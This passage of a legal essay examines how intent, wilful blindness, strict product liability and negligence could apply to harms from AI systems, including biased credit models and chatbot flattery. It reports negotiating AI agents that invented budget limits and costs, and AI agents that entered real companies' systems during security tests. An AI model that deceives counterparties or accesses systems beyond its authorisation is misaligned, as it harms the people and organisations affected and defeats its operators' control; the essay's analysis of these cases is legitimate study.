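Such records are most useful when the legal outcome depends on effects or reasonable care. When it depends on purpose, they could often help the defendant. A complete file on the postcode model would prove that nobody had thought about ethnicity, so the lender would willingly produce it. Plaintiffs may also fail to get the records they need, as the applicants suing Workday found when they asked for its bias tests. Few litigants could afford to retrain a large language model several times to find out which choice led to flattery.

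### Knowing, and choosing not to know

English criminal law has a category called oblique intent, which lies between purpose and mere awareness of a risk. The closest American category is "knowledge". If a man bombs an aircraft to collect insurance on it, he doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes, so a jury may find that he intended their deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) points out that, without such a category, a narrow definition of intent can excuse unacceptable results as unintended side effects. Ward and colleagues' definition would excuse the bomber for the deaths, just as it excuses Bob for destroying the car.

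A legislature could apply the same idea to discrimination by treating a company as acting intentionally if it keeps a model after learning that the model relies on a proxy. To stop companies from avoiding that knowledge, it could borrow the criminal-law doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. Gervais and Nay argue that a court may have grounds to infer a guilty state of mind when a company declines to use available tests on an opaque system in a high-risk setting. They also see a role for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The relevant decision would be a person's decision to deploy the system.

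Their own experiments suggest how this might work for emergent behaviour. In 100 simulated negotiations, AI agents invented budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions. A company that knows of such results can't easily claim to be surprised when its own negotiating agent lies. Claude Code, an AI tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation with little human steering, so they are better evidence that agents can do this than of how often they do.

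Wilful blindness has limits even in criminal law. In a 2011 patent case that borrowed the doctrine, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A lender that cancelled an audit after a worrying first result might meet that standard, but one that never thought of testing would not.

The larger problem is that lenders that test their models will nearly always find some disparity. If keeping the model then counts as intentional discrimination, the lender loses the business-need defence available under disparate impact, even for a model that relies on debt. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem by applying only when a company knows, or has deliberately avoided learning, that a criterion predicts nothing apart from group membership. That rule would cover the postcode model but not the debt model,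 and it would leave mixed cases unsettled.

### Liability without fault

A legislature could also impose liability regardless of anyone's state of mind. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for injuries from defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

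Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and physical injury, as well as medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It can also order the company to disclose evidence.

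This is a significant change for a family that blames a chatbot for a death, because it wouldn't matter whether someone wrote the harmful behaviour or it emerged in training. The manufacturer can still argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit that defence. The defence might protect a developer against a claim about an unforeseeable pattern, but it would be weak in a case about flattery, which developers already knew how to look for.

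The directive does not help a rejected job or loan applicant, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough by itself to support a claim. A companion proposal from the European Commission would have made causation easier to prove in claims based on a company's fault, which could have helped some of these applicants. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Extending liability without fault to discrimination would require a definition of a defective decision. People broadly agree that a car's brakes should work, but they don't agree on whether a credit model is defective because it approves 80% of one group and 20% of another. The answer may depend on whether the gap results from using postcode or debt. People would therefore still argue about whether the disparity was justified when deciding whether the model was defective.

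### AI agents that entered real systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. In some tests, the instructions described the environment as simulated, but a setup error had connected the agents to the internet. A person generally violates the main US computer-crime statute only by accessing a computer intentionally and without authorisation. British law also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

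The staff who ran such a test wanted the agent to break into practice machines. Unless they knew about the connection, they didn't intend it to enter anyone else's. The agent's behaviour was aimed at getting into the machine it attacked, but whether it was aimed at a real company's machine depends on what the agent had worked out about the target. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Investigators could rerun the test with clear evidence that the target was real. If the agent stopped, then mistaking the target for a practice machine would probably explain the original break-in, but if it carried on, that mistake would be a poor excuse.

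A prosecutor might try using the method in *Bockhorst* to combine one engineer's knowledge of the internet connection with the agent's deliberate attack. Criminal courts would probably resist, because the method would turn a configuration error into an intentional crime that no individual committed. A company that repeats such a test without checking the connection, after others have reported break-ins, is more naturally described as reckless, but recklessness doesn't satisfy a statute that requires intentional access. The EU directive wouldn't help a company whose systems an agent had entered, since only individuals can claim under it.

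A standard of reasonable care fits these incidents best. Checking whether a test environment can reach the internet is a small burden compared with the harm a break-in can do, and a negligence claim doesn't require anyone to have intended the access. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) suggest also designing agents to obey the laws that bind humans. Such an agent would need to look for signs that it had permission to enter a system, even if it had been told in its instructions that nothing around it was real.
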